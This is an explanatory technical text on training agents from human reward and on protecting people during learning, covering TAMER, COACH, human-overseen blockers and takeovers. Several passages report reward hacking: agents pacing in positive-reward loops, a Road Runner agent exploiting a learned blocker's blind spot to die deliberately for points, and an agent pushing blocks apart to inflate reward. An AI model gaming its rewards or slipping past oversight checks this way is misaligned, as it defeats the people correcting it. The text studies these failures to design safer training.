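Standard reinforcement learning software adds rewards up, so an engineer who connects a trainer's keys to an ordinary algorithm gets an agent that tries to maximise the trainer's total reward. This is a problem because people praise more than they punish. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five of them gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than punishment. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive scores even in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst.

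Generous scoring can create a positive circuit, which is a loop of actions whose human rewards add up to more than zero. A far-sighted learner repeats the loop instead of finishing the task. Suppose an agent has to walk 19 steps to a goal, the length of the shortest route in a maze that Knox and Stone used. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends at the goal. Stepping forward and back forever is worth

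$$1 - 0.5\gamma + \gamma^2 - 0.5\gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{1 - 0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

while walking straight to the goal is worth

$$1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{18} = \frac{1-\gamma^{19}}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor γ | Step forward and back forever | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25.4 | 17.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The trainer scored every step sensibly, but at γ = 0.99 the agent still does better by never reaching the goal. Its best plan is to walk 18 steps and then pace back and forth in front of the goal, which is worth 37.1. From the last square, entering the goal earns 1 and turning back is worth 24.6, so the trainer would have to press +1 about 25 times for the final step to make entering the better choice. At γ = 1 no number of presses would be enough, because endless pacing earns an unlimited total. With these scores, the agent enters the goal only if γ is below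 about 0.82.

Knox and Stone tested how often real trainers create such loops. They asked people online to teach a simulated robot to cross the maze and randomly assigned each person a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robots reached the goal. The difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been (p = 0.44). Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83%) gave scores that contained at least one positive circuit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the same count, but the preview in the 2014 article gives 86.6%, which doesn't match the article's own results. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative scores, half created a positive circuit.

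The robots in this experiment planned with a learned model of the trainer's scores, so errors in that model may have caused some of the circuits. But the corridor example has no reward model, and the trainer's own scores still produce the loop. Training directly on human scores therefore doesn't remove this problem.

Some trainers adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer in the 0.9 group said that the robot hardly responded to anything but the punishment key. An engineer could tell trainers to punish more than they reward from the start, but the trainers would have to make sure that no loop in the task has a positive total reward. Knox and Stone suspect that people would find this very unnatural.

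A positive circuit may also not be apparent early in training. In the hill-climbing task, Knox and Stone trained new agents for 4,000 episodes on reward models fitted to 19 earlier trainers. At γ = 1, agents often drove well at first, but all 19 ended with the worst possible performance, as did 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99. These agents collected more predicted human reward than the short-sighted agents that reached the top of the hill. The original trainers taught short-sighted agents and might have scored far-sighted ones differently. Still, an engineer who tested these agents early and then let training continue would often have approved an agent that later failed.

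The maze robot moved every 0.8 seconds, so at γ = 0.99 a reward one second away kept nearly 99% of its weight. The prosthetic arm used the same γ with far shorter steps, so a reward one second away counted for much less. Knox and Stone include it among the many earlier systems that discounted human reward heavily.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. A learner that maximises only its next reward won't stay in a loop to collect later ones. But the trainer then has to score every step of the route, because praise at the goal no longer affects the steps leading to it. If the trainer praises a fast arm movement and punishes only the collision that follows, a short-sighted learner won't learn to avoid the movement. The trainer has to punish the movement itself, before anyone can be sure that it will cause a collision.

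The other remedy is to make the task continuing, so that when the agent reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start and keeps counting rewards. Walking forward then earns +1 per step forever, a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 25.4 for pacing. A trainer who gives overly generous rewards no longer does damage, because adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of every plan equally, whereas in a task that ends it raises the value of the longest plan most.

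Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Robots with discount factors below 1 now did about equally well, but the more far-sighted ones adapted better when the researchers blocked the usual path. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots found another way to the goal within 100 steps, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Almost any robot's surroundings change after training, so this is a good reason to want a far-sighted learner, although more than half failed even at γ = 0.99.

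This success depended on the maze being tiny. The program recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task, so most learners plan mainly around situations close to their current one. When Knox and Stone limited the planning in this way, the median time to the first arrival rose from 70 steps to 250. The trainers' praise raised the estimated value of familiar squares, while unexplored squares kept their starting value of zero, so the robot stayed where it was. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning as a research problem.

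A continuing task has another drawback when accidents are possible. If trainers mostly give praise, ending an episode makes the learner lose future praise, whether the episode ends at the goal or in a crash. In a continuing task, the arm returns to the start after either outcome and can earn praise again, so only the trainer's penalty and the praise missed while starting again discourage a collision.

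Giving only negative scores rules out positive circuits, but if every step scores −1, the learner's best plan is to end the episode as soon as possible. Suppose a crash ends it after 5 steps and reaching the goal takes 19. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is −4.9 for crashing and −17.4 for finishing the task, so the learner crashes. Knox and Stone built a version of the maze with a pit closer than the goal, partly to represent such tasks.

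In that maze, when either the pit or the goal ended the episode, robots that planned over the whole maze succeeded less often than robots with weaker, local planning. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planners were worse at finding positive circuits. If so, a system can behave well merely because it is bad at maximising its scores, and a later upgrade to the learning algorithm could make it dangerous even if the trainers change nothing they do.

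### Treating each score as a grade

TAMER, which doesn't add rewards up, spreads each score over the recent actions that may have prompted it, using delay weights like those described earlier, and then adjusts its prediction for each of those actions. In the simplest case, where the predictions are stored in a table, the adjustment is

$$\hat h(s,a) \leftarrow \hat h(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[h - \hat h(s,a)\big],$$

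where $h$ is the trainer's score, $\hat h(s,a)$ is the predicted score for action $a$ in state $s$, and α sets how far each new score moves the prediction. In the corridor, TAMER would walk straight to the goal, because a step forward always has a better grade than a step back.

A model trained on a person's scores works if the trainer gives an action roughly the same score every time. Trainers often change their standards, so Knox and Stone suggested giving recent scores more weight. The model can then adapt to the new standards, but a new score can also overwrite an old one that was still right.

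MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case with their TurtleBot robot in which this happened consistently. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it for staying still in front of the ball, pressing the button many times in quick succession, and then rewarded it for driving towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

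For example, suppose the rapid presses had trained TAMER to predict 5 for staying still, and its prediction for driving forward was 3. A single press would then set a new target of 1. With α = 0.6, the prediction for staying still would fall to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, below the prediction for driving forward, even though the trainer meant the press as approval.

In a dangerous task, the correct action is often to stop. If a trainer presses the reward button hard and often while teaching a robot arm to stop near a person's face, but later gives only one mild press for stopping, the arm might start moving again. An engineer who uses TAMER should therefore give trainers a fixed scale with written definitions, count rapid presses as a single score, and ask trainers not to lower their praise as the learner improves. These instructions go against what people seem to do naturally.

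### Scores that change with the learner

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing a patch of green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and +50, with labels running from a mild electric shock and scolding up to praise and treats.

The researchers told each trainer beforehand that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two episodes, a bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog took a long way round, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the long way round, with the same first step in all three groups. The researchers compared the scores that trainers gave this step.

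| How the dog had behaved | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 |

The trainers tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. The scores for the previously bad dog differed from those in both other groups (p < 0.01 for each, corrected for multiple comparisons). The evidence that the previously bad dog's scores were positive is weaker, because it comes from a one-sided test that only just reached significance, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. The trainers had also heard a description of their dog before they saw it, so they may have responded to its reputation as well as its behaviour.

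MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, and it is why they treat the score as an advantage. It is a problem for TAMER, which relies on stable scores.

The experiment only partly supports reading people's scores as advantages. If an alright dog has always taken the long way round, taking it again is exactly average behaviour for that dog, so the advantage is zero, but the trainers gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog with the target they were teaching as well as with its own past. The direction of people's scores depends on the learner's habits, but the scores don't measure advantage accurately.

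Even so, MacGlashan and colleagues point out that scoring actions relative to the policy's habits lets the trainer stop praising good behaviour once it is established, because an action that the policy nearly always takes has an advantage close to zero. Under a grading system, the trainer would have to keep feedback consistent with earlier praise, or at least not contradict it.

### The COACH update

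COACH comes from an ordinary method for improving a policy. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable settings and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. To increase the expected return, the learner should move θ in the direction

$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $\nabla\pi(a \mid s)$ is the change in the settings that raises the probability of action $a$ fastest. This means the learner should make each action more likely in proportion to the return it leads to.

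Subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ leaves this direction unchanged. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so any increases are matched by equal decreases, and the terms with $V(s)$ cancel out. The difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is called the advantage.

The learner can't try every action at once. It takes one, and it takes likely actions more often than unlikely ones, so the program divides by the action's probability to compensate. COACH then puts the trainer's score $f$ where the advantage would go:

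$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose an arm extends quickly with probability $p$ and slowly otherwise, and a single setting θ determines $p$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The fraction in the update then equals $1-p$ after a quick extension and $-p$ after a slow one. Suppose also that α is 0.5 and the arm extends quickly 20% of the time, so θ is −1.39.

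If the arm extends quickly and the trainer presses +1, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of a quick extension rises to 27%. If it extends slowly and the trainer presses −1, θ rises by 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.1, and the chance rises only to 22%. Scoring the rarer action changes the policy more. Once the arm extends quickly 90% of the time, another +1 for doing so raises the chance only to 90.4%, so the trainer can stop pressing with little effect on the arm's behaviour.

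By the same arithmetic, presses of −1 reduce rare accidents slowly. Suppose the arm swings at its user's face once in 1,000 reaches. One press of −1 reduces this to about 6 in 10,000. Getting it below one in a million takes 14 presses, each given after another swing at the face. A single press of a separate harm button worth −20 would bring the chance below one in 10 million. In a neural network, however, such a large update may also change movements that were fine, so the engineer should then retest the rest of the arm's behaviour.

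### What the trainer would have to know

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges if the trainer's average score for each action equals either its true advantage under the current policy or its expected return $Q$. This is hard for a trainer who can only watch the learner, because they would need to know how likely the learner is to take every other action and what would follow from each.

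The result also guarantees only a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve. A larger change might give a much better or much safer policy. The result covers only the end of training, so it puts no limit on the harm the learner does before then.

A trainer with two buttons often can't meet the condition, even in principle. Suppose a fast movement saves half a second nine times out of ten and hits someone the tenth time. If the trainer scores these outcomes +1 and −1, the average is +0.8, but the true advantage is strongly negative. Following its update rule, COACH would make the movement more common.

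### COACH and TAMER on the same robot

In the TurtleBot experiment, the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy image data that the trainer, one of the paper's authors, couldn't see. It learned all five behaviours with COACH but only the three simple ones with TAMER. With TAMER, the trainer also often had to repeat old feedback after teaching something new.

The two harder behaviours combined simpler ones. To make the robot travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder. The trainer then put both objects in the room. By the end of the cylinder training, TAMER had lost part of what it learned with the ball, and the robot drifted off course.

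For the other behaviour, the trainer used a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder, where the trainer pressed +4. After that it went to the cylinder on its own. This worked because the +4 button credited a long history of actions. Its record of past actions took nearly four minutes to fade by half, compared with about half a second for the +1 and −1 buttons. TAMER had no equivalent. In a dangerous task, such a button would also reward any near miss on the way, so a trainer should use it only after an entirely safe attempt.

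The researchers present these results as qualitative. They don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, and the trainer used techniques that COACH was designed to support. The comparison shows that an expert can teach behaviours with COACH that the same expert could not teach with TAMER. It doesn't show how either method would perform with an ordinary trainer, or which would make fewer dangerous mistakes.

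### Correcting the discount

COACH's practical version credits each score to earlier actions as well as the latest one. This doesn't bias the updates if the scores are true advantages, because the advantages of later actions average to zero whatever the learner did before. With any other kind of score, crediting earlier actions amounts to adding the scores up, so discounting matters again.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH leaves out discounting. It behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1, so it can settle on a poor policy when trainers score the immediate reward of a step, or when they give 1 for the action they wanted and 0 for any other. For example, suppose one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and another gives 10 at once. The first is better only if γ is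 above 0.6, but COACH prefers it whatever γ is. Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that COACH can also go wrong with advantage scores, but they accept in their analysis that it should converge in that case.

Their corrected version, episodic COACH, counts the steps in each episode and uses the update

$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\,\gamma^{t} f_{t+1}\, e_{t+1},$$

where $e_{t+1}$ is the sum of the fractions $\nabla\pi/\pi$ for every action so far in the episode. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of score, provided that the trainer is consistent. In a 10-by-10 grid with programmed feedback, it performed well with all three. TAMER did badly when the scores were immediate rewards, since it never looks beyond the next one.

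The proof for right-or-wrong scores assumes the scores are added up over an endless run, so an engineer can't rely on it for a task that ends at the goal. Positive circuits can come back in such a task. In the 19-step corridor, with 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, pacing back and forth forever is worth 50.3 at γ = 0.99, while reaching the goal is worth only 17.4.

The correction also weakens scores that come late in an episode. At γ = 0.99, a score at step 500 has less than 1% of the effect it would have at the start. The prosthetic arm takes 500 steps in 2.5 seconds, so a penalty for hitting someone after that time would hardly change the arm's behaviour. For such a system, episodic COACH would need a γ much closer to 1, or much longer steps.

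### Learning from a camera

COACH needed hand-built image features to find the ball and the cylinder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. They tested this version, Deep COACH, in the block-building video game Minecraft, which they slowed down to give trainers time to react. Two of the paper's authors did all the training.

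Before any human feedback, part of the network learned to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game. The researchers then froze that part, so the trainer's scores adjusted only a small network on top of it. They also stored short stretches of experience that ended with a score and reused them in later updates. They kept the probabilities of the different actions close together, so that a few presses could change which action was most probable.

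In the easier task, the agent had to walk to a gold block. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it consistently within a few episodes, while the original COACH failed to generalise. In the harder task, it had to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Deep COACH learned to circle the room, but Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. Each Deep COACH agent needed fewer than 100 scores and 10 to 15 minutes of training. These figures come from five runs of the first task and three of the second.

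The Deep COACH agent also lapsed late in training, sometimes cutting across the middle of the room after a few updates from stored experience had disrupted its learned behaviour. It nearly always recovered after a few more updates, while some Deep TAMER agents never did. A brief lapse is harmless in a video game, but if a robot could hurt someone during one, its operators should freeze the policy so that it stops learning from old scores, and test it before using it near people.

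Reusing old scores also fits badly with the idea behind COACH, because the agent's behaviour has changed since the trainer gave them. Deep COACH corrects for the change in how likely the policy is to take the stored action, but it can't correct the score. The agent also always took its most likely action, because random choices would have confused the trainer, but the theory behind the update requires random choices. The convergence proof for COACH therefore doesn't cover Deep COACH, although the method is practical and its early results are encouraging.

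Its trainers, who knew the algorithm and had practised with it, gave mostly negative scores early in the first task, unlike the generous trainers in the maze and Tetris studies. An engineer who plans to use ordinary trainers can't assume they will score the same way.

### Asking only which attempt was better

Some methods use people's comparisons of attempts without inferring a reward from them. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) proposes one. "Zeroth-order" means that the program estimates which way to change the policy by trying small changes and seeing their effects.

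A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose one setting controls how fast a powered arm moves. The program runs the arm with that setting 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower, and people watch pairs of attempts and say which they prefer. If they choose the faster arm 55% of the time, the formula that RLHF uses for human choices implies that its attempts are worth about

$$\log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

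more. Dividing by the gap of 0.2 between the settings gives a slope of about 1. With a step size of 0.05, the program raises the speed setting by 0.05 and starts again. For a policy with many settings, it changes all of them at once in a random direction and moves along that direction or against it.

These comparisons always concern the current policy or something very close to it, whereas DPO usually learns from comparisons that people made beforehand. The method needs many comparisons. After 100, a result of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the slower arm might be the better one. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 400 comparisons. At that rate, 100 updates need 40,000 comparisons, or about 44 hours of judging at four seconds each. Using fewer comparisons per update makes each update noisier, so the program needs more updates. A neural network requires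 still more comparisons because it has thousands of settings or more, and most random changes to them have little to do with the change that would help.

The method also has to run altered policies that nobody has watched, so its early trials should take place in simulation. It suits a policy with few settings, and behaviour that people can compare easily but can't score.

### Matching the update to the score

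An engineer can test which kind of score her trainers give by adapting the virtual-dog experiment to her own task. She shows some trainers a few clumsy attempts and others a few skilled ones, then shows both groups the same mediocre attempt. If both groups score it alike, they are grading the action itself. If the first group scores it higher, the trainers are comparing it with the learner's earlier attempts.

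| What the trainer's score means | Suitable update | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate value of a step, in a task that ends | Add up rewards with a low discount factor | The trainer has to punish the approach to an accident as well as the accident |
| The immediate value of a step, in a task that restarts | Add up rewards with a high discount factor below 1 | An accident may cost the learner little more than the trainer's penalty |
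| A fixed grade for an action in a given situation | TAMER | A weaker score can undo a correct lesson |
| Right or wrong, compared with the behaviour the trainer wants | TAMER, or episodic COACH if the task never ends | If the program adds up the scores and the task ends, positive circuits can return |
| Better or worse than the learner's usual behaviour | COACH | The trainer may misjudge the learner's habits, and a small penalty barely reduces a rare accident |
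| Which of two attempts is better | Estimate the slope from comparisons | Training may need tens of thousands of comparisons and has to try unfamiliar policies |

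## Preventing harm while the system is still learning

Human reward comes after an action, so it can't prevent the first accident. Protecting people requires a safeguard that stops a dangerous movement before it happens or makes it harmless.

### Blocking actions in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without any catastrophes, meaning actions that the person in charge wouldn't accept even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive very slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

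At every step, a person saw the screen and the action the agent was about to take. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty in place of the game's reward. The program recorded every proposed action and whether the person had blocked it.

After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network on these records to imitate the person's decisions. This blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed. To keep misses rare, the researchers set it to block too much rather than too little, as long as the agent could still learn the game.

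Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers picked one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

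In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier for many games. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours of labelling to collect enough examples of the agent shooting at the other barriers, so they started some games with it in the centre or on the right. An engineer can do the same with a robot by starting some attempts close to a hazard while someone is ready to stop it.

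In all three games, a person can prevent the catastrophe at the last moment without any skill at the game. Many real accidents aren't like this. If a car enters a bend too fast, there may be no safe action left by the time the danger is obvious.

### Why large penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties but could carry out catastrophic actions once human oversight ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than everything an agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never increase its total reward by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate didn't appear to approach zero in any of the games.

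An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn from a penalty until it has tried a dangerous action or a similar one. This explains the early catastrophes but not why they continued. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent with a blocker still attempted catastrophes in the long run.

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per 100 episodes, still learning | Attempts per 100 episodes, learning switched off |
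|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always its most likely action | 7.9 | 0 |

The agent very likely kept trying to enter the forbidden zone because it was forgetting what it had learned. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers switched learning off. Removing random choices while the agent was still learning didn't help, so those choices were not the main cause. When an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no penalties, and updates made for other reasons can undo what it learned from earlier ones. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

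A policy trained on human scores can forget in the same way. If a robot arm hasn't swung at anyone for a month, the trainer has had no reason to press the harm button, so the policy has received no recent penalty for doing so. Freezing the policy prevents further forgetting, but it also ends the training. While the arm is still learning, something has to be ready to stop it every time it swings at someone.

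Engineers should also check whether their software shrinks large penalties. The algorithm used for Space Invaders reduced every reward to +1 or −1. A −20 penalty from a harm button would have counted as −1, too little to outweigh what the agent gained elsewhere in the game.

### What a learned blocker misses

Like a reward model, a blocker is learned and can fail in unfamiliar situations. Its mistakes are usually less damaging, because letting a dangerous action through doesn't reward the agent for taking it. But if the task itself rewards that action, training can teach the agent to exploit the gap in the blocker.

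This happened in Road Runner. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on Level 2. The first blocker stopped the agent from dying in the usual way, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen, wait in the corner and let the Coyote kill it. The blocker seems not to have classified that unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

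The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. The repair was quick, but an engineer can't wait for a robot to injure people before checking the labels.

The Pong blocker was much more reliable. It stopped every catastrophe attempted by several other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But that zone is always in the same part of the screen, so it is easy to recognise. If a blocker for a more varied danger caught all 120 new examples in a test, it could still miss up to 2.5% of similar cases by the rule of three, and the test would not measure how well it catches dangers that look different.

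Training a blocker also takes human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to learn from. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours.

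That was feasible only because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After it learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had behaved this well from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of round-the-clock watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many rooms, the estimate was at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach them all.

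A person could save time by watching only when the agent is near a known danger or somewhere new. But then the program that calls the person must never overlook a danger. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates the interventions too, using an agent that learns when to interrupt a robot, which correction to make and when to hand back control. It keeps human takeover as an external backstop. Any learned blocker whose mistakes could injure someone should have the same backstop.

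### Learning from accidents that never happen

The clumsiest part of training belongs in simulation, where a robot arm can hit a face without hurting anyone. The policy may still fail on the real device, where friction, lighting and sensor noise are different. Saunders and colleagues add that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, although tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. For example, a real user might lean forward to see what the arm is doing, which the simulation may not have included.

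If nobody has written a simulator, the system can learn one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this called ReQueST and tested it on simple two-dimensional tasks, with a program in place of human judges. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it with human judges in a three-dimensional virtual arena, where the agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate.

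1. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger. From their recordings, a neural network learned to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.
2. This network generated 500 clips of imagined behaviour. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good each moment was, and a reward model learned from the curves. This took eight hours.
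3. The program searched for imagined behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low. A contractor spent two hours scoring 200 of these clips, which exposed mistakes that the agent might otherwise have exploited.
4. In the arena itself, the agent imagined 128 possible futures of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and then planned again.

In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while recording. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. It then ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average.

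The researchers also repeated the process using only recordings without a fall, and the agent was about as safe. This is the most useful result for a dangerous task, because it shows that an agent can learn to avoid an accident that neither it nor its teachers have had.

In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and hardly ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it still touched the blocks sometimes.

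In ReQueST, people score only imagined clips and a reward model guides the agent, so the agent receives no direct human reward. The method also needed a programmed bonus for eating apples, because the contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple. Without the bonus, the best plan would have been to stand next to an apple forever.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers come without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper, so safe recordings may contain nothing that resembles the accident. They suggest practising with plastic cups. They tested their method in a virtual arena and leave the question of whether it works on a real robot to future work.

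### Limiting what the system can do

A limit on the system's actions works even if nobody knows what the policy is about to do. An engineer can cap a robot arm's speed and force, or the dose a drug pump delivers in an hour. As long as the cap is enforced outside the policy, learning can't weaken it.

A robot hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 10 to 40 centimetres in the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds a person usually takes to react. At 0.1 metres per second, it travels 2 to 8 centimetres and hits with one twenty-fifth of the energy. But a slow arm can still press on someone's throat, and a drug pump that stays below its hourly cap can still give a dose at the wrong time or fail to give one the patient needs.

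Training at low speed doesn't expose a policy to the momentum of a fast arm, so engineers should raise the speed limit in stages and supervise each stage as closely as the start of training.

Starting from a competent policy, such as one that copies human demonstrations, avoids most of the wild early movements. But Saunders and colleagues warn that even small departures from the demonstrations can lead to unsafe actions, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic ones. Starting this way makes accidents rarer but can't replace a limit or a blocker.

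### Taking over the wheel

A person can protect a car and teach it to drive at the same time. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a car without a hand-written reward formula by letting a person take over at any moment. Whenever this happened, the program gave the person's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1, then used these values to estimate how good other actions were.

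The table compares this method with others in a driving simulator. The last column is calculated from the totals because some methods trained for far longer than others.

| Method | Training steps | Share of steps driven by a person | Collisions | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm without a person | 1,000,000 | 0% | 45,120 | 45 |
| SAC, another standard algorithm | 1,000,000 | 0% | 7,940 | 7.9 |
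| HG-DAgger, which copies the person's corrections | 50,000 | 70% | 56 | 1.1 |
| Their method | 50,000 | 30% | 32 | 0.6 |
| A person driving throughout | 50,000 | 100% | 23 | 0.5 |

With takeovers, the learning car had only slightly more collisions than the person driving alone, although it chose 70% of the actions. The person still had 23 collisions driving alone, so takeovers can't eliminate all harm.

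The researchers then trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, at ten steps per second. The driver took over often during the first 10,000 steps and less often after that. Takeovers temporarily increased when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles appeared at around 50,000 steps. By 80,000 steps the car could complete its route unaided. Removing the driver at 45,000 steps because takeovers were becoming rare would have left the car without human supervision just before the hardest part of its training.

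Other studies also found fewer takeovers as training went on. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the screen showed where a simulated car was heading, and the person took over if the predicted path led to a collision. Takeovers became less frequent over 20,000 steps. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), drivers corrected a system with the pedals or by changing its set speed. The share of driving time with corrections fell significantly but never reached zero.

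Intervention rates are easy to misread because researchers measure them in different ways. Suppose a person takes over ten times in 100 seconds, for one second each time. The next day, they take over four times in 100 seconds, for five seconds each time. The number of takeovers has fallen by 60%, but the share of time under human control has doubled from 10% to 20%. *AURA* (2026) found this pattern in simulated tests of a city navigation system, where longer takeovers made new ones less frequent. A falling rate can also mean that the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

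People don't always make good corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots supervised one as it learned three simulated tasks. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do, according to reference estimates of how well each action served the task, so a learner should not treat every correction as ideal. *UniIntervene++* describes RLIF, which instead gives a negative reward when a person begins to take over and doesn't assume that the correction was close to ideal.

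Corrections can also come late. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds. When the correction is late, the recording contains the car's mistake followed by the driver's rescue, and a policy that copies all of it may learn to make the mistake first. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) deals with this by making extra copies of the recording in which the driver's correction starts earlier, in steps of half a second. This can help the car avoid repeating the mistake, but the driver still has to react in time when it first happens.

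### Choosing a protection for each hazard

An engineer can decide between limiting, blocking and scoring by taking one hazard at a time.

1. Write down the worst thing that a single occurrence could do with the device at full power. Include harm from stopping or doing nothing.
2. If that outcome is tolerable, let people score the behaviour.
3. If not, look for a limit that makes it tolerable and still allows the device to do its task. Build the limit outside the policy.
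4. If the remaining harm is still too serious, work out whether a person or a sensor could recognise the danger in time to block the action.
5. If neither limiting nor blocking is enough, don't train that behaviour on the real device. Change the task, or train in simulation until a reliable protection exists.
6. Provoke the hazard on purpose, with a dummy in place of a person, to check that the protection works. Repeat this whenever the policy, speed or task changes.

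For the fourth step, the time to spare is

$$t_{\text{spare}} = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{react}} - t_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the person, $v$ is the device's speed, and the other terms are the time needed to react and the time needed to stop.

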